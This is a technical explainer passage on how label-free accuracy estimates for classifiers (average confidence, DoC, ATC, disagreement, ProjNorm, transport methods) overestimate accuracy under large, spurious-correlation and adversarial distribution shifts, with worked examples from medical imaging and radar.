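# How label-free accuracy estimates fail under large, spurious-correlation and adversarially chosen shifts

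## What is a label-free accuracy estimate, and when does it come out too high?

A label-free accuracy estimate is a prediction of a classifier's accuracy on new data, made without labels (the correct class of each input). A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and its accuracy is the share of inputs it assigns correctly. People usually measure accuracy by comparing the classifier's answers with labels, but collecting labels takes money and expert time, and they often arrive long after the classifier is in use. Label-free estimates instead use the probabilities that the classifier outputs for the unlabelled inputs, its agreement with a second classifier, or how its parameters change when it is retrained.

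A change of hospital is a standard example of distribution shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets from real applications in which the test data differ from the training data. One of them, Camelyon17, contains small patches of microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumour tissue. Models with standard training classified 93.2% of patches correctly on held-out data from the training hospitals, but only 70.3% at a hospital outside the training set. Half the patches contain tumour, so random guessing would get 50%. Earlier work cited in *WILDS* attributes most of the variation between hospitals to how they stain their slides.

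The new hospital does not have the 70.3% figure. It has the classifier, the developers' figure of 93.2%, and its own slides, which no pathologist has labelled. If the hospital uses the developers' figure as its estimate, the estimate will be 22.9 points too high. Wildlife monitoring has the same problem. On photographs from camera traps outside the training set, macro F1, a score that gives rare and common species equal weight, fell from 47.0 to 31.0. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) proposed one of the estimates below with an X-ray classifier at a new hospital in mind. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) has similar motivating cases, using skin-lesion photographs from different institutions and MRI scans from different scanners.

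### Source, target and the kinds of shift

The source is the distribution from which the developers drew their labelled training and validation data. The target is the distribution on which people then use the classifier, and it comes without labels. For an input $X$ with true label $Y$, let $f_k(X)$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to class $k$, let $\hat Y$ be the class with the highest probability, and let $C$ be that highest probability, known as the confidence. Accuracy on source and target is then

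$$A_S = P_S(\hat Y = Y), \qquad A_T = P_T(\hat Y = Y).$$

The developers can measure $A_S$ on validation data, but without labels they can only estimate $A_T$. We call this estimate $\hat A$. If $\hat A$ is higher than $A_T$, the overestimate is $\hat A - A_T$, in percentage points.

Source and target data can differ in several ways. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, a clinic may see more elderly patients, but identical scans still mean identical diagnoses. Under label shift, the class proportions change but each class looks the same, as when a disease becomes rarer. Koh and colleagues instead distinguish between target data from domains absent from the training set, such as a new hospital, and subpopulation shift, in which familiar subgroups appear in different proportions. *Leveraging Unlabeled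 Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) also tests subpopulation shifts in which the subgroups themselves are new.

Any of these shifts may involve a spurious feature, which is correlated with the label in the source but may not be in the target. For example, a stain colour might happen to be common among one hospital's tumour slides. People can also create a shift deliberately, either by selecting real, unaltered test examples on which a given estimate fails (a selected shift) or by changing inputs slightly so that the model misclassifies them (adversarial examples).

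### Calibration

Most of the standard estimates start from the confidence, so they depend on how confidence relates to being right. A classifier is calibrated on a distribution if, among the inputs to which it gives confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ of its predictions are right:

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid C = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Averaging both sides over the inputs gives $P(\hat Y = Y) = E[C]$. A perfectly calibrated classifier's mean confidence therefore equals its accuracy, as Guillory and colleagues point out, and can be computed without labels.

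Calibration depends on both the classifier and the data distribution. Developers can get close to it on the source, usually by temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant, chosen on validation data, before converting them into probabilities. But nothing guarantees that the classifier will stay calibrated on the target. Suppose a classifier gives confidence 0.8 to sharp images, on which it is always right, and also to blurred ones, on which it is right 60% of the time. If the source has equal numbers of each, the classifier is right on 80% of them, matching its confidence. If 90% of the target images are blurred, it is right on only 64%, so its mean confidence overestimates its accuracy by 16 points. The change in the mix of images causes this error, even though the labels keep their meaning and each image gets the same confidence as before.

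*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses the same identity to monitor safety classifiers, which screen content for harm, and says the identity holds "within calibration, not through drift."

### Estimates built on confidence

Average confidence (AC) takes the mean confidence on the target as the estimated accuracy:

$$\hat A_{AC} = E_T[C].$$

AC's overestimate is $E_T[C] - A_T$, the average overconfidence on the target. Errors can cancel in this average, so a classifier that is overconfident on half its inputs and underconfident on the rest can still have an AC equal to its true accuracy. In practice the errors tend toward overconfidence. Guillory and colleagues describe AC as overly optimistic on shifted versions of ImageNet (a large, widely used collection of labelled photographs), and Li and colleagues found that performance estimates from uncalibrated confidence consistently exceeded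 true performance on every metric they examined.

Difference of confidences (DoC) corrects for whatever overconfidence was already there on the source. It starts from source accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence:

$$\hat A_{DoC} = A_S - \big(E_S[C] - E_T[C]\big).$$

Subtracting $A_T$ and rearranging gives the overestimate:

$$\hat A_{DoC} - A_T = \big(E_T[C] - A_T\big) - \big(E_S[C] - A_S\big).$$

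So DoC comes out too high exactly when the classifier is more overconfident on the target than on the source or, equivalently, when accuracy falls further than confidence does. The correction helps. On six natural variants of ImageNet and a dozen architectures, Guillory and colleagues found that source accuracy alone missed the true accuracy by 23 points on average, AC by 9.2, and DoC in the form above by 7.2. (They also give a figure of about 5 points for a version that feeds DoC into a regression, but they had to fit that regression on artificially corrupted images with labels.)

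If the developers choose the temperature so that mean source confidence equals source accuracy, the source term is zero and AC and DoC become the same estimate. In experiments by Garg and colleagues on natural shifts of ImageNet, the average error was 18.1 points for AC and 8.1 for DoC before temperature scaling, and 6.0 and 5.8 after it.

That paper labels its AC and DoC formulas as estimates of error, but their right-hand sides estimate accuracy. Taken literally, its DoC formula would predict a lower error rate when confidence falls. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) labels both as accuracies, matching the versions here.

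The main proposal of Garg and colleagues is average thresholded confidence (ATC), which replaces the mean with a count. Let $s$ be a score that is high when the classifier is confident. It can be the confidence itself or the negative entropy $\sum_k f_k \log f_k$, which is highest when all the probability sits on one class. ATC picks a threshold $t$ on labelled source data so that the share of inputs above it equals the source accuracy, and then counts the share of target inputs above the same threshold:

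$$P_S(s > t) = A_S, \qquad \hat A_{ATC} = P_T(s > t).$$

For example, if source accuracy is 93.2%, $t$ is set so that 93.2% of the validation patches score above it. If 85% of the new hospital's patches score above $t$, the estimated accuracy there is 85%.

The inputs above the threshold are either right or wrong, and the right answers are either above or below it. Subtracting the accuracy from the estimate removes the part they share, namely the right answers above the threshold, and leaves

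$$\hat A_{ATC} - A_T = P_T(s > t,\ \hat Y \neq Y) - P_T(s \le t,\ \hat Y = Y).$$

ATC picks $t$ so that these two probabilities are equal on the source. Even if the score separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, the estimate is accurate as long as wrong answers above the threshold and right answers below it are equally common on the target. ATC overestimates accuracy when the wrong answers above the threshold outnumber the right answers below it.

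The balance often holds roughly. On the natural ImageNet shifts just mentioned, ATC with negative entropy was off by 0.8 points on average after temperature scaling. But averages like this use absolute errors, so they don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier.

### The disagreement estimate

One can also leave confidence out altogether. Train a second classifier $h'$ in the same way as the first, $h$, but with a different random seed, run both on the unlabelled target inputs, and take the rate at which they disagree as the error rate:

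$$\hat A_{GDE} = 1 - P_T(h \neq h').$$

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name generalization disagreement equality (GDE) for the case in which expected disagreement equals expected error. Estimating accuracy this way requires a second training run.

Jiang and colleagues found that, on ordinary test data from the source, the disagreement between two networks stayed close to their error. This is surprising because two classifiers that each have error rate $\varepsilon$ can disagree on anything from no inputs (if they make identical mistakes) to $2\varepsilon$ of them (if they never err on the same input). When the two networks were trained on separate halves of the training data, the true error was typically between 0.9 and 1.0 times the disagreement. When they shared the training data and differed only in initial weights or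 in the order of the examples, it was between 1.0 and 1.3 times the disagreement. The second arrangement is the practical one because it needs no extra labels, but it tends to overestimate accuracy even before any shift. For example, a disagreement of 20% may go with an error of 26%.

They also trained networks on one style from a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and tested them on the others. With pre-trained networks, the equality held approximately except when training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, or training on sketches and testing on photographs.

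Their explanation is again calibration, but of an ensemble. Imagine training a great many networks with different seeds, and let $q_k(X)$ be the fraction of them that predict class $k$ on input $X$. The ensemble is calibrated, in the sense that the theorem needs, if among all pairs of an input and a class with vote share $q$, the class is the correct one in a fraction $q$ of cases. Multiplying by $q$ and adding up over all the pairs gives

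$$E\Big[\sum_k q_k(X)\,\mathbf{1}[Y=k]\Big] = E\Big[\sum_k q_k(X)^2\Big].$$

The left side is the chance that a randomly drawn network is right, and the right side is the chance that two randomly drawn networks agree. So disagreement equals error on average over training runs. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) restates this result, along with a bound showing that the gap between disagreement and error is at most a suitable measure of the ensemble's calibration error. But measuring calibration error on the target requires target labels.

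For a particular pair of classifiers there is no need for ensembles, only for counting. The two agree when both are right or when both give the same wrong answer. The first is right when both are right or when it alone is. Subtracting,

$$\hat A_{GDE} - A_T = P_T(h = h' \neq Y) - P_T(h = Y,\ h' \neq Y).$$

This estimate counts the same wrong answer from both classifiers as a success, and a right answer that the second classifier doesn't match as a failure. It is too high whenever shared wrong answers are more common than unmatched right ones.

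Some other methods produce a score that rises and falls with accuracy instead of an accuracy estimate. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proposes the size of a training gradient on the target data as the score. ProjNorm retrains a model on its own target predictions and measures how far the parameters move. Such a score can overestimate accuracy only after someone fits a line from score to accuracy on labelled data, and the resulting estimate may be too high if that line does not hold on the target. Estimates from agreement-on-the-line, an observed linear relation across many models between their agreement on source and on target, also depend on a fitted trend.

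### One example, four estimates

Two classifiers each predict labels for the same 1,000 inputs from the target. If we had the true labels, we could divide the answers as follows.

| Outcome | Inputs | The classifiers |
|---|---:|---|
| Both right | 600 | agree |
| Both wrong, same answer | 250 | agree |
| Only the first right | 70 | disagree |
| Only the second right | 60 | disagree |
| Both wrong, different answers | 20 | disagree |

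The classifiers disagree on 150 inputs, or 15%, so GDE gives an accuracy of 85%. The first classifier is right on 670 inputs, or 67%, so the estimate is 18 points too high. The identity gives the same gap, since 250 shared mistakes minus the 70 inputs that only the first classifier got right leaves 180. The second classifier is right on 660 inputs, 60 of which only it got right, so its gap is 250 minus 60, which is 190 inputs, or 19 points. The 20 inputs on which both are wrong in different ways add equally to disagreement and to error, so they don't affect the gap.

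Without labels, we can see only the totals of 850 agreements and 150 disagreements. If the 850 agreements had been 800 shared right answers and 50 shared mistakes, GDE would still have estimated 85%, but the first classifier's true accuracy would have been 87%, two points above the estimate.

ATC can produce the same gap using only the first classifier. Suppose 850 of the 1,000 inputs score above the threshold, and the classifier gets 620 of these right and 230 wrong. Of the 150 below the threshold, it gets 50 right and 100 wrong. The estimate is 85%, but the accuracy is still 67%. The gap is the 230 wrong predictions above the threshold minus the 50 right ones below it, which is again 180 inputs.

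For the two remaining estimates, suppose the classifier had 92% accuracy and 95% mean confidence on the source, and its mean confidence on the target is 88%. AC gives 88%, which is 21 points above the true target accuracy of 67%. DoC subtracts the seven-point fall in confidence from the source accuracy and gives 85%, which is 18 points too high because overconfidence grew from 3 points on the source to 21 on the target.

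GDE, ATC and DoC all give 85% here, but they may well all be wrong for the same reason. If there is a block of inputs on which any network trained on this source makes the same mistake with high confidence, that block produces shared mistakes, confident mistakes and excess confidence at once, so the agreement between the estimates adds little evidence that 85% is correct.

### Why no estimate works for every shift

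Could a cleverer statistic recover the hidden split between right and wrong agreements? Not in general. Garg and colleagues grant the estimator everything that unlimited data could provide, namely the full source distribution $p_S(x,y)$ and the full distribution of target inputs $p_T(x)$. They then prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the target is identifiable if and only if these two, together with the assumptions one makes about the shift, leave a single possibility for $p_T(y \mid x)$, the probabilities of the labels given the inputs. One direction is immediate. For the other, take two classes, 0 and 1, and suppose that two candidates for those probabilities both fit everything observable. Build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever the first candidate makes label 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever it makes label 1 less likely. This classifier has a strictly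 higher error under the first candidate, yet the available data are identical, so any method returns the same number in both cases and is wrong in at least one. (The theorem concerns methods that are supposed to work for any classifier. One can escape it by assuming something about the classifier instead, but that is still an assumption.)

Their illustration compares covariate shift with label shift. Source inputs come from two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, and target inputs come from the same two curves in different proportions. These target data fit either kind of shift. A simpler version uses two colours, dark and pale. Suppose that half the source patches are tumour, that 90% of tumour patches and 30% of normal patches stain dark, and that the classifier labels every dark patch as tumour. Its source error is 20%. At the new hospital, 360 of 1,000 patches are dark. Under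 covariate shift, a dark patch is still normal with probability 25% and a pale patch is still tumour with probability 12.5%. The classifier therefore makes 90 false alarms and misses 80 tumours, an error of 17%. Under label shift, the staining rates within each class stay fixed, so 360 dark patches imply 100 tumour patches and 900 normal ones. The classifier then makes 270 false alarms and misses 10 tumours, an error of 28%. Because the unlabelled data are the same in both cases, a method that estimates the error correctly under one shift is off by 11 percentage points under the other.

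Garg and colleagues state that the two error rates in their bell-curve example differ for every classifier. This is slightly too strong because of a sign error in the derivation. The rates are equal when the source classes are equally common and the cut-off is midway between the curves. The conclusion still holds, because the argument needs only one classifier for which the rates differ. Unlabelled data also can't be relied on to show which kind of shift has occurred. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats this as generally difficult or impossible.

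Every estimate therefore rests on an assumption about the shift, stated or not. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) assumes covariate shift. Li and colleagues restrict their claims mainly to changes of scanner, protocol or site, where they found that calibration on the source remained informative, and they warn against relying on it when the patient population or the labelling conventions change. For more severe shifts they recommend a small labelled sample from the target. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar result for classifiers that output sets of possible labels. It finds that source labels and unlabelled target inputs are not enough under unrestricted shift, but that a labelled audit is. Such an audit can be quite small when one knows which inputs to label. In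 the example with dark and pale patches, a pathologist could distinguish covariate shift from label shift with reasonable confidence from about twenty dark patches, since a quarter of them are normal under covariate shift and three quarters under label shift.

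## Does the overestimate grow as the shift gets larger?

The standard estimates usually overestimate accuracy by more as the shift gets larger, if the size of a shift is measured by how much accuracy the classifier loses. Much of the evidence comes from Rosenfeld and Garg's 2023 paper *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, which tested four estimates on 11 image datasets. These include small everyday photographs with artificial corruptions, satellite images from later years, the Camelyon17 tumour slides, and four datasets built from ImageNet in which the target contains unfamiliar subgroups (BREEDS). Three others change the style of picture, for example from photographs to sketches or from computer-rendered objects to real ones.

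The classifiers also differed in how they were trained. Some learned only from labelled source data. Others used FixMatch or BN-adapt, which also draw on unlabelled target images. A separate group used domain-adversarial training, which penalises a network when its internal features make source and target images easy to tell apart.

For each classifier and target, they computed AC, DoC, ATC with negative entropy, and confidence optimal transport (COT), all after temperature scaling on source data. COT estimates error as the optimal transport distance between the classifier's output probabilities on the target and the class proportions of the source. Their main measure is coverage, the share of error estimates that are at least as high as the true error. A method with 10% coverage therefore overestimates accuracy 90% of the time.

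| Estimate | Training | Coverage | Mean overestimate, where too high | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AC | other | 10.0% | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| DoC | other | 16.7% | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| ATC | other | 28.9% | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| COT | other | 25.5% | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| AC | domain-adversarial | 3.3% | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| DoC | domain-adversarial | 1.7% | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| ATC | domain-adversarial | 13.3% | 9.7 | 8.5 |
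| COT | domain-adversarial | 16.7% | 9.5 | 8.1 |

Judging by the standard errors, each of the upper four rows summarises 90 predictions, so AC was too high on about 81. The paper's own proposal, a bound designed to be conservative, had much higher coverage. Domain-adversarial training reduced coverage for all four estimates. A plausible reason is that it makes target features resemble source features, so the outputs also resemble source outputs, whether or not they are correct.

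### What an average error conceals

Nearly all of the mean absolute error of about 7 points for ATC and COT came from overestimates. The table shows that estimates were too low less often, and by only a few points. For ATC, 71.1% of predictions were too high, by 8.24 points on average, which accounts for 5.86 of the 6.65-point mean error. The other 28.9% account for the remaining 0.79 points, so they were too low by only about 2.7 points on average. The same calculation gives 1.6 points for AC, 1.5 for DoC and 2.3 for COT.

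An average also depends on which shifts go into it. Suppose an estimate misses by 2 points on 90 mild shifts and by 40 points on 10 severe ones. Its mean error is 5.8 points, which is typical of neither group. This may partly explain why ATC missed by only 0.8 points on the natural ImageNet shifts of Garg and colleagues, but by 6.7 here. In a more recent example from Li and colleagues, ATC missed by 4.4 points on average over 197 shifts in three classification tasks. When they took a classifier trained on very unequal class sizes and tested it only on the two rarest classes, the standard methods missed by 27.0 points on average, and still by 21.7 after they recalibrated each class separately.

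Correlations can conceal more still. Many papers report $R^2$, the share of the variation in true accuracy that a straight line through the estimates explains. Suppose an estimate follows the rule

$$\hat A = 40 + 0.5\,A_T$$

exactly, in percentage points. Its $R^2$ is a perfect 1. Yet it is 5 points too low when the true accuracy is 90%, and 20 points too high when the true accuracy is 40%.

This example also helps in interpreting Rosenfeld and Garg's scatter plots, where the gap between estimated and true accuracy widens as true accuracy falls. Some of that widening is arithmetic, because the gap grows whenever an estimate falls by less than a point for each point of accuracy lost. An "estimate" that always returned 80% would show the effect very strongly. The widening alone therefore doesn't establish much about how these methods fail. The coverage figures are more informative, because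 if the estimates had the wrong slope but were otherwise centred on the truth, we would expect them to be too low on mild shifts about as often as they were too high on severe ones. They were too high on most shifts, and the error was largest where true accuracy was lowest and a user would most need a warning.

### How accuracy can fall while the outputs stay the same

AC, DoC, ATC and COT all use the classifier's outputs, so they can detect a change in the data only if it changes those outputs. But a classifier learns nothing during training about features that never varied in the source data.

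Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, constructed a linear model whose outputs are unaffected by the shift. Each input has 1,500 coordinates. The first 1,000 vary independently with variance 1 in both the source and the target. The last 500 are always zero in the source but vary with variance $\sigma^2$ in the target. The true label is the sign of $x_1 + x_{1500}$ in both.

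A linear classifier fitted to 500 source examples, using the shortest weight vector that reproduces their labels, puts no weight on the last 500 coordinates. Those coordinates are zero in every source example, so weight there would lengthen the vector without improving the fit. On the target, the classifier's output therefore depends only on the first 1,000 coordinates, whose distribution has not changed, so the distribution of outputs is the same for every value of $\sigma$. The AC, DoC, ATC and COT estimates don't change with $\sigma$, and neither does the expected disagreement between two classifiers fitted this way.

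The error does move. Take the most favourable case, a classifier that has learned the source rule perfectly and predicts the sign of $x_1$. On the target the true label is the sign of $x_1 + \sigma z$, where $z$ is an independent standard normal variable. The two signs differ with probability

$$P_T(\hat Y \neq Y) = \frac{\arctan \sigma}{\pi},$$

since they correspond to two directions in the plane that are $\arctan\sigma$ apart. Accuracy is 100% at $\sigma = 0$, 75% at $\sigma = 1$, about 65% at $\sigma = 2$ and about 60% at $\sigma = 3$, and it approaches 50% from there. An output-based estimate that was correct on the source stays at 100% throughout. Its overestimate is 0, then 25, 35 and 40 points.

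The regression version makes the split between what the outputs contain and what the error depends on explicit. Let $\theta_\star$ be the true weight vector, $P$ the projection onto the directions that the source inputs span, and $\tilde X$ the matrix of $m$ target inputs. The fitted weights are $P\theta_\star$, so

$$\text{outputs} = \tilde X P\theta_\star, \qquad \text{squared error} = \tfrac{1}{m}\,\lVert \tilde X (I-P)\theta_\star \rVert^2 .$$

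The outputs contain only the part of the true rule that lies within the source directions, and the error depends only on the part outside them.

The labelling rule is the same in source and target, so this is a pure covariate shift. But assuming covariate shift helps an estimator only where the source contains comparable inputs, and no source input has a nonzero value in the new coordinates. Real networks are less extreme. They usually start from random or pre-trained weights rather than zero, and new features tend to overlap with old ones, so confidence usually falls somewhat under shift, though not necessarily as far as accuracy.

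### ProjNorm: looking at the parameters instead

Yu and colleagues proposed ProjNorm to capture some of the information missing from a classifier's outputs. It applies to classifiers made by fine-tuning a pre-trained network (training it further) on the labelled source data.

1. Run the classifier on $m$ target inputs and record its predictions as pseudo-labels.
2. Take a fresh copy of the pre-trained network and fine-tune it on the target inputs with those pseudo-labels.
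3. Fine-tune another fresh copy, in the same way, on $m$ labelled source examples.
4. Compute the Euclidean distance between the parameters of the two fine-tuned copies. A larger distance predicts a higher error.

In the linear example, step 2 amounts to finding the shortest weight vector that reproduces the old classifier's outputs on the target inputs. When $\sigma$ is large, small weights on the new coordinates produce large outputs, so the shortest vector shifts some of its weight onto them. The distance between the retrained model and the original therefore rises with $\sigma$, although the outputs do not.

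ProjNorm would also rise if the new coordinates were irrelevant. Suppose the true label depended on $x_1$ alone. The classifier that predicts the sign of $x_1$ would then make no mistakes at any $\sigma$, yet retraining would use the same inputs and pseudo-labels as before and give the same distance. ProjNorm measures how unfamiliar the inputs are, so relating it to error requires an assumption. The theory's main assumption is that the true weight vector has the same length when projected onto the source directions as onto the target directions. In a linear approximation of a network, tested on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the two lengths were within a factor of two of each other on most of the datasets.

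The connection stayed strong under artificial corruptions. The tests applied 18 kinds of corruption, such as snow and motion blur, at five severities to CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Averaged over three network architectures, $R^2$ was 0.972 for ProjNorm, 0.939 for ATC and 0.916 for average confidence. Most of the difference came from the hardest datasets. All the methods did well when the true error was below 40%. Above that, ATC and average confidence often underestimated the error, while ProjNorm still tracked errors as high as 90%.

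They also fitted a line from each score to the true error and compared the residuals. The residuals of ATC and average confidence had a correlation of 0.98, and those of ATC and the disagreement score had a correlation of 0.84. ProjNorm's residuals had correlations between −0.19 and 0.05 with those of the other methods. This supports the earlier suspicion that GDE, ATC and DoC may all be wrong for the same reason. A second estimate is therefore much more useful if it is based on something other than the model's outputs.

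ProjNorm has costs of its own. It needs a fairly large target sample: on CIFAR-100, $R^2$ was 0.942 with 1,000 target images but only 0.466 with 100. It also reacts to differences that do no harm. To test label shift, the authors sorted the CIFAR-100 classes by difficulty and split the ordinary test images into five sets, from the hardest 20 classes to the easiest 20. ProjNorm typically predicted too much error on these sets and did worse than the other methods. That is a safer mistake than predicting too little, but a monitor that raises the alarm whenever the mix of classes changes will soon lose its users' attention. (On adversarial inputs it errs in the dangerous direction.)

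*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* turns the distance into an accuracy by comparing the output distributions on source and target. This may well lose some of the independence from the outputs that makes ProjNorm useful.

### Newer scores under severe shift

The success on corrupted images did not extend to all natural shifts. Xie and colleagues tested ProjNorm on Office-31 and Office-Home, two collections of pictures of office and household objects in different styles. Its average $R^2$ was 0.162 on Office-31 and 0.135 on Office-Home, while their own gradient score reached 0.608 and 0.837. The Office-31 figures are rough because the dataset provides only six pairs of source and target. On one of the BREEDS datasets, they also found that ProjNorm and a score based on how far apart the classes lie in feature space were no longer linearly related to accuracy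 when error was high, while the gradient score still was.

The gradient score works as follows. Each target input with confidence above 0.5 receives its predicted label, and every other input receives a random one. The score is the size of the gradient that these labels produce in the network's final layer. For an input with features $z$ and assigned label $\tilde y$, the gradient for class $k$ is

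$$\big(f_k - \mathbf{1}[k=\tilde y]\big)\,z .$$

If the network gives its predicted label a probability of 0.99, the factor in front of $z$ is at most 0.01 in size. A confident mistake therefore adds almost nothing to the score unless its features are unusually large. Xie and colleagues explicitly assume that the classifier makes its mistakes mostly where its confidence is low. A severe shift that produces confident mistakes violates this assumption.

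Yu, Li and colleagues, a different team from ProjNorm's, ran a broader test in *ODP-Bench* (October 2025). It covered ten estimators, 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each estimator on each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between the models' predicted and true performance, which is 1 if the estimator ranks the models correctly and −1 if it reverses their order. They counted an estimator as effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

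Nine of the ten methods were effective on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but many failed on natural shifts. The correlation for MaNo, a matrix-norm score that measures the overall size of the table of predictions, fell from 0.84 on corrupted CIFAR-10 to 0.15 on ImageNet-V2 (a fresh collection of ImageNet-style photographs) and 0.02 on the camera-trap photographs. The energy score MDE had a correlation of −0.83 on corrupted CIFAR-10 but 0.32 on Camelyon17, so reversing its sign wouldn't make it work on both. DoC had a correlation of −0.51 on Camelyon17, so a hospital using it to choose among models would have tended to pick the worse ones.

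It is less clear whether severity is responsible. The benchmark tested severity directly using neighbourhood invariance, which measures how often a prediction stays the same after small changes to the input. Its rank correlation fell as the corruption grew stronger on two sets of corrupted images. But nine of the ten estimators were effective on NICO++, which has a large shift in background, and ATC scored 0.97 there. The proposed explanation is that NICO++ changes the inputs a lot but the relation between inputs and labels only a little. If that is right, the visible size of a shift doesn't reliably indicate how far an estimate can be trusted.

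We also can't tell from these results whether the overestimate grows for the newer scores. A rank correlation depends only on order, so estimates that were 30 points too high for every model would still get a perfect 1.

### Radar detectors and the transport estimates

The most direct recent evidence on level comes from *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers used recordings from a coastal radar in China, made roughly hourly over three days as the sea state changed. A detector has to decide whether an echo comes from a target, such as a buoy or a ship, or from clutter, which is reflections from the sea. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and estimated the error of each on the 70 other recordings, giving 560 estimates per method.

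To avoid the averaging problem, the study sorted the recordings into bands by true error rate, computed the estimates' mean absolute error within each band, and weighted the bands equally. (In the earlier example of 90 mild shifts and 10 severe ones, this would give 21 points instead of 5.8.) With two classes, the error on this measure was 32.2 points for AC, 31.5 for DoC and 27.1 for ATC. With five classes, it was 38.3 for AC, 35.1 for DoC and between 31 and 32 for ATC. All three methods' errors rose markedly with the true error rate, and the plots show that the estimates were far too optimistic when that rate was high. The 2023 pattern therefore also appears in a different kind of data.

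Two transport estimates did far better. POT, which is constructed the same way as COT, missed by 3.8 points with two classes and 9.5 with five. TPOT, which adds an ATC-style threshold, missed by 2.2 and 6.2. This is surprising because COT was hardly better than ATC in the 2023 benchmark.

The definition suggests an explanation. Give each of the $m$ target inputs a label, $\pi(i)$ for input $i$, so that every class receives the same share as in the source, and choose the assignment that maximises the mean probability of the assigned labels:

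$$\hat A_{POT} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_{\pi(i)}(x_i).$$

Without the restriction on class shares, each input would receive its most probable label and the formula would reduce to AC. POT therefore never exceeds AC, and is lower only when the classifier predicts the classes in the wrong proportions.

Suppose a recording contains 500 targets and 500 patches of clutter, the same proportions as in training, and the detector gives 98% confidence to every prediction. If it misses 300 targets and makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is 70%. The detector has labelled 800 echoes as clutter, but POT has only 500 clutter labels to assign, so it must assign a target label to 300 of those echoes, even though the detector gave each only a 2% probability of being a target. POT therefore estimates the accuracy as $(700 \times 0.98 + 300 \times 0.02)/1000$, or 69.2%, while AC estimates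 it as 98%.

Suppose the detector misses 150 targets and raises 150 false alarms. Its accuracy is again 70%, but it labels 500 echoes as each class, so the proportions match and POT gives 98% as well. Transport estimates detect mistakes that are mostly in one direction but can miss those that cancel. Changing sea clutter may well cause mistakes mostly in one direction, whereas mistakes among dozens of object classes can cancel in more ways. This would explain the difference between the two studies, though neither tested it.

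Zang and colleagues also assume that the class proportions do not change much between training and use. If a recording contains 800 patches of clutter and 200 targets, and the detector labels every echo correctly with 98% confidence, its outputs match those of the detector that missed 300 targets. POT again gives 69.2%, although the true accuracy is 100%. An operator who doesn't know how often targets appear cannot tell from the outputs which detector is in use.

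## What happens when a spurious feature stops predicting the label?

When a classifier relies on a spurious feature that stops predicting the label, its accuracy can fall sharply while its confidence barely changes. Chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), are a much-studied example. X-rays that show a drain often come from patients with the condition, so a classifier can score well by detecting drains. But the patients who most need a diagnosis have not been treated yet, so they have no drain.

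In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a standard network on X-rays in which 75% of the images with pneumothorax showed a chest drain and 75% of those without it did not. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random ill patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUROC was 0.995 on test images where drain and pneumothorax were both present or both absent, and 0.226 on images where only one was present. In the second group, it usually scored a healthy patient with a drain above an ill patient without one. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 test images. The shortcut has a milder effect in ordinary archives. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites earlier work in which a network reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images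 with drains and 0.770 on images without.

An extreme case is a classifier that bases its predictions only on whether an image shows a drain. Suppose half of the source images show a drain, 75% of the patients with drains are ill, and 75% of those without are healthy. The classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.75 and is right 75% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated on the source. Now suppose that half of the target images also show a drain, but drains are unrelated to the disease. Accuracy falls to 50%. Every confidence is still 0.75, so AC and DoC still give 75%, and two classifiers of this kind never disagree, so GDE gives 100%. If the correlation reverses, so that only 25% of the patients with drains are ill and only 25% of those without are healthy, accuracy is 25% and AC is 50 points too high. If it strengthens, so that both figures are 95%, AC is 20 points too low.

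### Why training produces the reliance

It is not obvious why a classifier would use the drain if the lungs alone were enough for the diagnosis. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies this question in tasks where a true feature completely determines the label. Its running example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels, trained on photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand.

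In the simplest version, the true feature is always $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, and the background matches it 90% of the time. A max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, gives the background no weight, and would do the same if the background matched 99% of the time. So correlation alone doesn't explain why classifiers rely on the background.

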